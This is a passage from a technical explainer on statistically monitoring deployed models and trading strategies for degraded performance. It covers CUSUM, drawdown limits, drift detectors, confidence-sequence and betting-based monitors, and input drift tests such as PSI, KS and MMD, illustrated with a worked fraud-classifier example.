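For a given false-alarm interval, only a higher D can make the delay much shorter. Traders raise D by removing noise unrelated to the strategy. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, show that the variance of a portfolio's return is the variance from its market exposure plus the variance of the rest of the return, called the residual. Suppose a fund has an alpha of 10% and a residual volatility of 10%, and moves one for one with a market whose volatility is 16%. Its total volatility is then 19%. If its alpha vanishes, a monitor of total returns takes 6.3 years on average to raise an alarm, while a monitor of residual returns takes 3.4 years. The gain depends on a good estimate of the fund's market exposure, and there is no gain for a strategy that is already market-neutral.

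Traders can also score the predictions directly, using the information coefficient, which is the correlation across many stocks between predicted and actual returns. A strategy that predicts returns for 500 stocks every month makes 6,000 predictions a year but earns only 12 monthly returns, so the predictions might seem to provide hundreds of times more evidence.

It does not, because a well-built portfolio already combines all these predictions into its return. According to the fundamental law of active management, which Grinold introduced in 1989:

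information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

Breadth is the number of independent predictions a year. With a breadth of 6,000, an information coefficient of 0.026 gives an information ratio of 2, and therefore a D of 2 a year if the skill disappears. Scoring the predictions directly gives the same D as measuring the portfolio's returns. The standard error of a correlation over 6,000 independent predictions is about 0.013, so with a year of scores the true coefficient is two standard errors above zero.

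Scoring predictions directly helps when the portfolio reflects them poorly, as in the many funds that cannot bet on falling prices or must limit how much they trade. Clarke and colleagues measure this loss with a transfer coefficient, which is the correlation between the predictions and the positions actually held, adjusted for risk. It multiplies the right-hand side of the law. If it is 0.5 in this example, the live information ratio is only 1. Monitoring returns then has a delay of 3.4 years. Monitoring the information coefficient has a delay of 1.4 years, which is shorter only because it uses evidence that portfolio construction discards.

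Even this gain may be smaller in practice, because the law assumes that the information coefficient is constant and the predictions are independent. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* finds that the average coefficient divided by its standard deviation over time gives a more consistent estimate of the information ratio. Predicting more stocks would not remove variation in the true coefficient. If its monthly value has a standard deviation of 0.05, the information ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3 and the detection delay rises from 1.4 years to 2.4.

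### Getting more evidence about an AI system

An AI team can often get more evidence by auditing more cases. Raising the number of audited cases from 100 to 500 a month cuts the fraud team's average detection delay from more than nine months to less than three. This works less well for rare, severe failures, since even a large audit may not contain one.

Audits also provide more evidence if reviewers give graded scores instead of a pass or fail. Suppose the scores of a chatbot's answers follow a normal distribution and the lowest 5% count as failures. If all scores drop by 0.17 standard deviations, the failure rate rises to 7%. D is then 0.0038 per answer for the pass-or-fail results and 0.014 for the scores. With 100 audits a month, using the scores cuts the delay from over nine months to about three and a half. The advantage is smaller if most answers stay as good and only a few become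 terrible. More generally, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing observations to a simpler summary never raises D and usually lowers it.

In a language-model example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model gave to the correct answer cuts the variance by two thirds. That would triple D for the same fall in the average score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) also recommends continuous measures over accuracy for many benchmarks, though it compares models during development rather than monitoring deployed ones.

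Many teams use another language model to grade the answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that the grading model's errors add to the variance of the scores. If these errors vary as much as the true quality does, D in the chatbot example halves and the delay becomes about six months.

Much as traders remove market noise, a monitor can remove noise shared by two models by running both on the same cases and tracking the difference in their scores. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for choosing between models, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. For a monitor, the difference is less noisy than the model's own score only if the correlation between the two sets of scores is above 0.5. The difference may also stay the same during a real failure, such as when fraudsters change their methods and both models get worse.

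Monitoring early partial outcomes can speed up detection by weeks. Suppose 40% of the fraud classifier's errors are discovered within two days, perhaps because customers phone about blocked payments, while the rest take six weeks. When the full error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the rate of errors discovered within two days rises from 2% to 2.8%. D falls to 0.0015, so the monitor needs about 5,700 outcomes, but it raises the alarm about eight days after the change rather than more than six weeks after it. This assumes that the share of errors reported early stays the same, and other substitutes for outcomes need stronger assumptions.

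### When observations depend on each other

Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related cases and ρ is the correlation within a group. For groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. The reduction was larger for a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error tripled after allowing for questions on the same passage, which makes the test equivalent to about 1,000 independent questions.

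Fraud cases can form such groups when one gang attacks many cards. With a divisor of 3.4 and a suitably adjusted threshold, the fraud team's delay grows from two and a half days to about a week. If the team left the threshold unchanged, groups of errors would push the total over it so often that the false-alarm interval would shrink from 20 years to a few weeks. The team can check for this by running the monitor on stored outcomes from a healthy period, in their original order. A year of records would be enough to reveal an interval of a few weeks, though not to confirm one of 20 years.

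## Testing outcomes as they arrive

Many teams check a deployed model by running an ordinary significance test at regular intervals. A 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but only for a single check on a sample whose size the team fixed in advance. If the fraud team runs a separate 5% test on each week's outcomes, a healthy model has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

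Pooling all outcomes since deployment reduces false alarms from repeated testing but doesn't eliminate them. By the 50th weekly test, a healthy model has about a 32% chance of having failed at least once, and this chance approaches certainty if the tests continue indefinitely. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, shows the effect in a simulation of yes-or-no outcomes. An ordinary lower confidence bound for their average, set to have a 10% chance of being wrong, was wrong about 10% of the time when checked once. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed the bound as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

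One remedy is to divide the 5% among all future tests. If each test gets half the allowance of the one before, the bound never narrows, because the number of standard errors required grows as fast as the standard error shrinks. The bound does narrow if the allowance shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/n² for the nth test, but the 52nd weekly test still requires a result more than four standard errors from the baseline. Sequential tests are more efficient because they account for repeated checks from the start.

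### CUSUM

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates one number after each outcome:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n)

The total W starts at zero, and ℓ_n is the evidence from outcome n. To detect a rise in the fraud classifier's error rate from 5% to 7%, each error adds 0.34 and each correct decision subtracts 0.021, as calculated earlier. The total therefore tends to rise when the error rate is above a break-even point just under 6%, and to fall when it is below. For normally distributed measurements, the equivalent rule adds each measurement minus a reference value, which is best set halfway between the healthy and failed averages. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, explains that a negative total is reset to zero because it only means that recent data look healthy, and discarding it lets the chart start fresh when a change begins.

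An older method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm only if the latest observation or batch is extreme by itself. Xie and colleagues note that it has the best chance of catching a change as it happens, but loses information by ignoring earlier data. If a broken data feed causes 200 errors in a day instead of about 50, the chart catches it that day. If the error rate rises only to 7%, a daily chart with one false alarm in 20 years takes five or six days to raise an alarm, about twice as long as CUSUM.

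CUSUM needs three settings: the healthy level, the failed level and the threshold. A mistake in the healthy level is the most dangerous. Suppose a team assumes a healthy error rate of 5% and sets the threshold to give one false alarm in 20 years. If the true healthy rate is 5.5%, false alarms come every few months. If it is 6%, they come about every two weeks, because the running total no longer tends to fall. A wrong guess about the failed level does less damage. If the failure is worse than expected, the total rises faster and the alarm still comes early, though a chart designed for that failure would be slightly quicker.

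### CUSUM for fund managers

Philips, Yashchin and Stein introduced CUSUM to fund management in 2003. A common claim is that it takes 40 years to establish whether an actively managed fund outperforms its benchmark. They reported that CUSUM could detect in 40 months that a manager had become average. *cusumActMgr*, an R implementation of their method, is designed to detect a fall in the information ratio from 0.5 to 0. Its documentation gives a detection delay of 41 months and a false-alarm interval of 84 months. With D at 0.125 a year and a delay of 41 months, the formulas in the previous section give a nearly identical false-alarm interval of 85 months.

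Comparing 40 months with 40 years is unfair because part of CUSUM's advantage comes from accepting much weaker evidence. A conventional test needs (2/IR)² years to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors, which is 16 years for an information ratio of 0.5 and 40 years for one of 0.32. If an investor wanted only one false alarm in 40 years, CUSUM's detection delay would be almost ten years. An investor with 50 good managers who accepts one false alarm per manager every seven years should expect about seven false alarms a year, so an alarm can only be a reason to look more closely.

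The method also depends on a good estimate of volatility. The source code of an earlier version, *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Management*, divides each month's excess return by a volatility estimated from earlier months, so if volatility suddenly rises, the first bad months look more extreme than they are. The code updates the estimate faster when a return is far out of line with it, which limits the problem to the first few months.

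Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a recent version, which measures alpha after removing a manager's changing exposure to investment styles. It defines a good manager as one with an information ratio in the top quarter of peers and a bad manager as one in the bottom quarter. After each period N, the total is updated by

L_N = max(0, L_{N−1} − IR_N + (good IR + bad IR)/2)

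and the alarm threshold is

−ln(α) / |bad IR − good IR|

This is CUSUM with the usual halfway reference value. It measures L in standard deviations of return rather than in units of evidence. Dividing the threshold by the gap between the two ratios converts it to the same scale.

Morgan Stanley Investment Management presents α as a limit on the chance that a good manager's total is above the threshold at time N. For independent, normally distributed returns, this is correct for any single date chosen in advance, but α doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm at some point over years of monthly checks. If α is 5% and the good and bad ratios are 0.5 and −0.5, a good manager has roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm within ten years.

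A theorem on e-detectors, described below, guarantees that repeated checks against this threshold have a false-alarm interval of at least 1/α observations. With monthly returns and an α of 5%, that is only 20 months. The actual interval in this example is more than 30 years, and the detection delay is more than four years. An investor who wants a particular interval should therefore calculate it from the delay formulas or by simulation, instead of using 1/α.

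If the returns are monthly, both information ratios must be monthly too, which means dividing the yearly ratios by √12. Using the yearly gap would set the threshold about a third as high as it should be and cause a false alarm about every two years.

### Drawdown limits

Many traders watch a simpler quantity, the drawdown, and cut or stop a strategy when it becomes too deep or lasts too long. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, of the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, worked out what a healthy strategy should look like. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2017), they model cumulative profit as a random walk with a steady upward drift. They then calculate the length and depth that the drawdown in progress at the end of a ten-year record would exceed with a probability of only 5%:

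5% length ≈ 2.14 / SR² years

5% depth ≈ 1.50 / SR × yearly volatility

For the strategy in the running example, with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, the limits are 2.1 years for the drawdown's length and 15% for its depth. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the depth limit doubles to 30%. The length formula gives 8.6 years, but it overstates the limit when the drawdown could fill most of the record. The exact calculation gives a 5% chance that the drawdown has lasted seven years or more. Rej and colleagues believe that managers and investors tend to underestimate how long and deep normal drawdowns can be.

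A drawdown limit is a special case of CUSUM. After each return r, the drawdown becomes

drawdown_n = max(0, drawdown_{n−1} − r_n)

because a profit reduces it, a loss increases it, and a new high resets it to zero. This is Morgan Stanley's recursion with a reference value of zero. The reference value lies halfway between the good and bad ratios, so the bad ratio must be the good one with its sign reversed. A drawdown limit is therefore tuned to detect a strategy that turns from making money to losing it at the same rate. For a good ratio of SR and a bad one of −SR, Morgan Stanley's threshold at an α of 5% is ln(20)/(2 × SR), or 1.50/SR, which is the depth limit that Rej and colleagues found by fitting a curve.

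The depth limit therefore has the same weakness under repeated checks. A healthy strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 exceeds its 15% limit about once every eight years. The limit is tuned to the wrong change, but this adds surprisingly little delay. If the strategy's alpha vanishes and it merely stops making money, the limit takes 2.2 years on average to raise an alarm, and a CUSUM tuned to that change takes almost as long at the same false-alarm rate. For one false alarm every 20 years, the trader would set the limit at 19%, and the average delay would be 3.6 years, compared with 3.4 for the CUSUM.

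The length limit is less efficient because it doesn't depend on how much the strategy has lost. Under the random-walk model, it gives a false alarm about every 22 years for the same strategy and takes 4.3 years to detect that the alpha has vanished. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm interval detects this in 3.5 years.

Rej and colleagues give three possible explanations for a breach. The strategy may have been unlucky, its Sharpe ratio may be lower than the trader assumed, or the random-walk model may understate how often large drawdowns occur. Real returns have more extreme values than the model allows, their volatility changes, and one loss can make the next more likely. All of these lengthen or deepen drawdowns. Rej and colleagues still prefer caution, and suggest lowering the assumed Sharpe ratio until the observed drawdown is exactly at the 5% limit. By their depth formula, a 20% drawdown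 at 10% volatility would lower the ratio from 1 to 0.75. This is the highest ratio that still passes the test, so the best estimate of the true ratio could be well below it.

Drawdowns suit trading because a strategy that earns nothing is not worth running, which makes zero profit a natural reference value. A classifier has no natural reference value, so before the fraud team could plot a drawdown of its correct decisions, it would have to choose the error rate at which the curve should stay flat, and the resulting method would be CUSUM.

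### DDM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

Machine-learning researchers developed their own tests for streams of labelled data, including the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004. DDM tracks the model's error rate since monitoring began, p, and its standard error, s, and stores the values of both when p + s is at its lowest. It gives a warning when p + s rises above the stored p plus twice the stored s, and raises an alarm when p + s rises above the stored p plus three times the stored s.

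DDM averages over the whole record, so it takes longer to detect a change after a longer healthy period. If the fraud classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 7% after 100,000 healthy outcomes, DDM needs roughly 7,000 more outcomes to raise an alarm. After a million healthy outcomes, it needs roughly 22,000. CUSUM needs about 2,500 in either case. DDM also repeats a check designed to be run once, so its threshold of three standard errors doesn't correspond to a known interval between false alarms.

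The Page-Hinkley test subtracts the average so far and a small tolerance from each error indicator (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) and keeps a running sum of the results. It raises an alarm when this sum is more than a set amount above its lowest past value. Xie and colleagues write CUSUM in the same form, as a running sum minus its past minimum. The important difference is that Page-Hinkley takes its baseline from the live data, so it can miss a slow decline, like any monitor whose baseline keeps changing. With a fixed baseline, the test becomes CUSUM.

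ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent outcomes and tests many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to choose its length. ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps. After a real decline in the model's performance, the higher error rate becomes the baseline, which suits a model that automatically retrains on the current window.

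### Monitoring risk with confidence bounds

The monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2021 tests for harmful shifts by comparing two bounds. The upper bound U covers the error rate before deployment, and the lower bound L_t covers the average error rate over the first t live outcomes. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance

The lower bound, L, is a confidence sequence. It is built to hold at all times at once, so the team can check it as often as it likes. If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires independent outcomes and a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. It doesn't require the error rate to stay constant or the team to know what kind of shift to expect.

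*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of U, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured error rate, where δ is the permitted chance of being wrong and n is the number of test cases. If the fraud team measured a 5% error rate on 1,000 cases, this bound would be 9.3%, which is too high to be useful. An exact bound for yes-or-no outcomes would be 6.5%. Adding a tolerance of 1 percentage point to the exact bound puts the alarm level at 7.5%, so a rise to 7% would count as acceptable. If the error rate is 10% from the first day of deployment, even an ideal lower bound would take about 900 outcomes to pass the alarm level.

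In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. They counted a distortion as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another experiment, they added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, and only the densest consistently set off the alarm. A monitor that reacts to any change in the images would not have distinguished these harmful changes from the harmless ones.

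This monitor's main weakness is that it tests the average error rate since deployment. Suppose the fraud classifier works normally for 100 days and its error rate then rises from 5% to 10%. The average takes another 100 days to reach 7.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution, going back to Lorden, that starts a new test at every outcome and raises an alarm when any test does. If each test has at most a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the combined monitor has a false-alarm interval of at least 1/δ outcomes. This works best with a fixed alarm level, such as an error rate of 6%. If the level comes from an estimated baseline that is too low, the same mistake affects every test.

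Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the monitor to models that adjust themselves to live inputs. They score each prediction with the version of the model that made it, and compare the average with the original model's error rate. The team running the model can then see whether the adjustments are keeping performance acceptable, which matters because they sometimes reduce accuracy to almost zero without any visible fault.

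### Betting against the model's health

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe monitoring as a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model's error rate is above a limit ε. After each outcome, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and λ is the size of the bet. The bettor can change λ at any time, but must choose it before seeing the next outcome and keep it small enough that wealth cannot become negative. If the true error rate is at or below ε, no bet can have a positive expected gain, whatever the betting strategy. The bettor's wealth is then an e-process. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ on a healthy model is at most δ, so reaching 20 is evidence at the 5% level, no matter how often the team looked.

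The betting strategy affects only the speed of detection. Bets that are too small gain little from each error, while bets that are too large lose too much on the correct decisions between errors. The best λ for detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% is 1.05. An error then doubles the bettor's wealth, and a correct decision reduces it by 5.3%. Each multiplier is the outcome's probability at a 10% error rate divided by its probability at 5%, so the logarithm of the bettor's wealth is CUSUM's total without the resets.

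Without resets, a bettor who starts early can lose almost all their wealth before the failure begins. With bets tuned to a rise from 5% to 7%, ten healthy days of 1,000 outcomes each typically reduce the logarithm of wealth to about −34. After the failure, the bettor needs about 9,000 outcomes to get back to the starting wealth. A more cautious strategy that lowers λ when bets are losing would reduce the losses, but would need time to raise its bets again.

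Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor, with a wealth of 1, at every outcome. One way to combine the bettors is to add up their wealth, as in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. If L_n is the factor by which outcome n multiplies each bettor's wealth, the total is easy to update:

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/a, which guarantees an average of at least 1/a outcomes before a false alarm. While the model is healthy, the bettors cannot expect to gain, so their expected total wealth at the time of the alarm is at most the expected amount they have put in. They put in 1 per outcome, so that amount equals the expected number of outcomes before the alarm. Their total wealth is at least 1/a when the alarm comes, so the expected number of outcomes must also be at least 1/a. To average at most one false alarm in 20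 years at 1,000 outcomes a day, the fraud team would set the threshold at 7.3 million.

A team can also track only the richest bettor, which is a form of CUSUM. The threshold 1/a is valid here too, and the theorem that proves this also gives the minimum interval for Morgan Stanley's threshold. But 1/a can be far too cautious, because one bettor's wealth is much smaller than the total. To guarantee no more than one false alarm every 20 years on average, a trader using daily returns would set the threshold at about 5,000. If returns are normally distributed and the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, the richest bettor takes 15 years to reach that threshold and the combined wealth takes 4. When the fraud classifier's rate rises from 5% to 7%, the richest bettor takes about 3,900 outcomes and the combined wealth about 2,600. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when a team cannot calculate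 a tighter threshold. An ordinary CUSUM with a calculated threshold is still slightly faster, at 3.4 years and 2,500 outcomes.

E-detectors are most useful when nobody knows the distribution of healthy outcomes. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results vary too irregularly for a simple statistical model. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points, and looked for a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to above +1. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014-15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A trader could cap extreme daily returns in the same way before placing bets. When the size of a possible failure is unknown, the monitoring team can average several e-detectors, each tuned to a different size, and the false-alarm guarantee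 still holds.

A team could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show that a team can do this by giving the bettors smaller starting stakes that add up to at most 1. Later bettors then start with very little, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time the model has been running. This kind of limit makes sense for a three-month trial, but a long false-alarm interval is more practical for a model that may run for years.

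In all these examples, the bets rely on a known healthy error rate or a fixed limit. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) monitors text and images using an estimate from stored healthy data instead. Its guarantee is therefore only approximate, but the approximation improves as the stored sample grows.

### Ten outcomes by hand

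Suppose the fraud team monitors for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, and the classifier misclassifies the fifth, eighth and ninth of ten payments. In CUSUM, an error adds 0.693 to the statistic and a correct decision subtracts 0.054. In the betting version, an error multiplies a bettor's wealth by 2 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.947.

| Payment | Outcome | CUSUM total | Wealth of a single bettor (e-process) | Combined wealth of all bettors (e-detector) |
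|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0.90 | 1.84 |
| 3 | correct | 0 | 0.85 | 2.70 |
| 4 | correct | 0 | 0.81 | 3.50 |
| 5 | error | 0.69 | 1.61 | 9.00 |
| 6 | correct | 0.64 | 1.53 | 9.47 |
| 7 | correct | 0.59 | 1.45 | 9.92 |
| 8 | error | 1.28 | 2.89 | 21.8 |
| 9 | error | 1.97 | 5.78 | 45.7 |
| 10 | correct | 1.92 | 5.48 | 44.2 |

The single bettor lost a fifth of the starting wealth on the first four correct decisions, while CUSUM's total stayed at zero. That loss is the only difference between the two, because e^1.92 multiplied by the remaining 0.81 is 5.48. The combined wealth grows even during those four decisions, because a new bettor adds 1 each time. It would level off at about 18 if the classifier made no errors.

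None of the three raises an alarm. With an average of one false alarm per 24,000 outcomes, or 20 years at 100 audited cases a month, CUSUM's threshold is 6.2 and the e-detector's is 24,000. The single bettor raises an alarm at a wealth of 20, which two more errors in a row would reach. Its threshold is much lower than the e-detector's because it allows a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's life. This makes the single bettor quick when a model is bad from the start, but it is slow if the model fails later.

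### Choosing a test

The table compares the tests on the two running examples. Where a test allows it, the delays assume one false alarm in 20 years. "Fraud" means a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% at 1,000 outcomes a day, and "strategy" means a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0.

| Test | Assumptions | Guarantee against false alarms | Speed | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Independent outcomes, known healthy distribution, chosen size of failure | Average interval, from formulas or simulation | Fraud: 2,500 outcomes; strategy: 3.4 years | Models with a well-measured baseline |
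| Drawdown depth | Random walk with steady drift and volatility, known Sharpe ratio | The published limit covers a single date; a 19% limit gives the 20-year interval | Strategy: 3.6 years | A simple check on a trading strategy |
| DDM and Page-Hinkley | Independent outcomes, early live data are healthy | No known interval at the usual settings | Fraud, DDM: about 7,000 outcomes after 100 healthy days | Quick experiments with plentiful labels |
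| ADWIN | Independent outcomes with a known maximum | Limited chance at each step | Depends on the length of the healthy window | Models that retrain automatically |
| Risk monitor with confidence bounds | Independent outcomes, loss with a known maximum | Limited chance of any false alarm, ever | At least 900 outcomes for an error rate of 10% from the first day; very slow for later failures | Trial periods and new deployments |
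| Single e-process | Bets with no expected gain on a healthy model | Limited chance of any false alarm, ever | Fast from the first day; slow for later failures | Trial periods and audits with a fixed limit |
| E-detector with combined wealth | Bets with no expected gain on a healthy model | Average interval of at least 1/a outcomes | Fraud: 2,600 outcomes; strategy: 4 years | Long-running models whose outcome distribution is unknown |

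## Comparing live inputs with a reference sample

Every test in the previous section requires outcomes, which may take six weeks to arrive for a disputed payment. The payment data is available immediately, so a team can compare these live inputs with a reference sample, which is stored data from a period when the model worked. This can reveal some changes long before the outcomes come in. Drift tests compare whole populations, such as this week's payments and last year's, while anomaly scores measure how unusual a single case is.

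### Four drift tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of cases at or below any given value. If 62% of the reference payments but only 50% of the live ones are for $40 or less, the gap at $40 is 12 percentage points. With 1,000 cases in each sample, a largest gap of about 6 points is significant at the 5% level. For changes in rare, extreme values, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test instead. A model with 50 features needs 50 tests, and the usual Bonferroni correction sets the significance level for each at 5%/50, or 0.1%.

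Banks monitor credit models with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into groups by a feature or by the model's score, and add up over the groups:

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may require rebuilding the model. Many banks still use these thresholds.

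Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The squared statistic is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average within the live sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. It is close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution. To judge significance, the team shuffles the cases between the samples many times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original.

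The last method trains a classifier to tell reference data from live data. The classifier learns from half of the cases and predicts which sample each of the rest came from. If the samples are the same size and it is right clearly more than half the time, the data have changed. The classifier also identifies the live cases that look least like the reference data, which reviewers can examine first.

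### A harmful shift below the warning level

Suppose a fraud model's payments fall into three groups, and that the model is much less accurate in the last:

| Group | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 2% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 5% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 20% |

The PSI is 0.063, well below the customary warning level of 0.10. But the total error rate rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, an increase of over a quarter. This is a pure covariate shift, since nothing has changed within any group. PSI does not reflect this increase because its formula does not include the error rates.

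Suppose instead that the share of payments made by phone rises from 50% to 90%. The PSI for that feature is 0.88, more than three times the level at which a bank might rebuild its model. The error rate stays at 6.5% if the model ignores this feature, the feature has no bearing on fraud, and the other inputs keep their old mix.

Finally, suppose that all shares stay the same but fraudsters find a trick that doubles the error rate in group C. Total error rises to 10.5%, but the PSI is zero. No test on the inputs alone would detect the change, because the inputs are the same as before.

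A drift test also can't show why an input changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender then runs an enquiry on every potential customer for marketing. The extra enquiries raise customers' predicted risk, though their actual risk hasn't changed. The paper treats this as a measurement problem that does not really affect accuracy, but a bank that kept using the model would overestimate its customers' risk.

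### How sample size changes the verdict

If the population has not changed, the number of live cases multiplied by the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. For three groups the 5% limit is 5.99, so a PSI of 0.063 is statistically significant with 96 or more live cases. With a million cases, a PSI of 0.000006 is significant. Moving 0.1 percentage points of payments from group A to group C would produce that PSI and add less than 0.02 percentage points to the error rate.

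Real populations always change a little, so a large enough sample makes almost any comparison statistically significant. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients from different years by age, sex and type of cancer. With 240,000 to 310,000 patients a year, most chi-square tests were significant even after a Bonferroni correction. Cramér's V, which measures the size of a difference on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.09 in these comparisons.

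A fixed PSI threshold has the opposite problem of causing false alarms in small samples. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten groups and 50 live cases, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples from an unchanged population. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* drew 30 daily batches from unchanged census data and used a threshold of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than 2 with batches of 200. The chi-square rule helps explain this, because with ten groups and 50 cases the PSI of an unchanged feature averages about 9/50, or 0.18.

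Potgieter and colleagues propose first setting a tolerance, such as a shift of at most 5 percentage points in any group's share, and raising an alarm only when the data show a larger shift. The team can derive the tolerance from the harm it is willing to accept. In the three-group example, a 5-point shift can raise the total error rate by at most 0.9 points if the error rate within each group stays the same.

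Tests also differ in how many cases they need to detect a shift. Rabanser and colleagues altered handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The best method overall applied KS tests to the model's output probabilities rather than to the pixels. It detected the shift in 47% of trials with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The classifier method detected it in only 21% of trials with 100 images but 67% with 10,000, because it needs data to learn from. MMD on compressed images detected it in 43% of trials with 100 images and 61% with 1,000.

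These rankings depend on the kind of shift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested a change in people's ages alone, and the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, while MMD at its default settings almost never did. A test that covers all the features together can be less sensitive to a change in one of them. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth.

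### Scores for single cases

A few very unusual inputs can go unnoticed in a population average. In a study by Rabanser and colleagues, the best test, given 100 images, detected a shift 64% of the time when the shift affected every image, but 25% of the time when it affected a tenth of them. The researchers suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a few inputs are very unusual.

An anomaly score, or out-of-distribution score, rates how unusual a case is compared with the training data. The simplest scores measure distance. The Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations from the average and allows for correlations between features. If two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, a case that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.5. A case that is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual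 by itself. Density methods estimate how common similar cases were in training, which works better than measuring distance from the average when the training data form several separate clusters.

A classifier's confidence, usually its highest output probability, can be computed without an extra model. It falls when an input lies near the boundary between two classes. But high confidence does not show that an input resembles the training data, because a neural network can also be very confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on.

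A bank can use anomaly scores to send a single odd payment to a human reviewer before acting on the model's decision. A population test cannot single out a payment this way. Anomaly scores do not help detect the shift from group A to group C, because each payment in group C is as ordinary as before. They also cannot detect a change in the relation between familiar inputs and outcomes.

An anomaly score can be used to monitor the whole population of inputs by counting how many cases it flags. If the fraud team sets its limit so that 1% of reference payments exceed it, about 10 of the 1,000 payments each day will be flagged when nothing has changed. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 1% to 2% would take about two and a half days to detect it. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% takes just as long, but only after a six-week wait for disputes. However, the alarm shows only that strange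 payments have become more common, and the model may still be accurate on them.

### Whether input alarms coincide with lost accuracy

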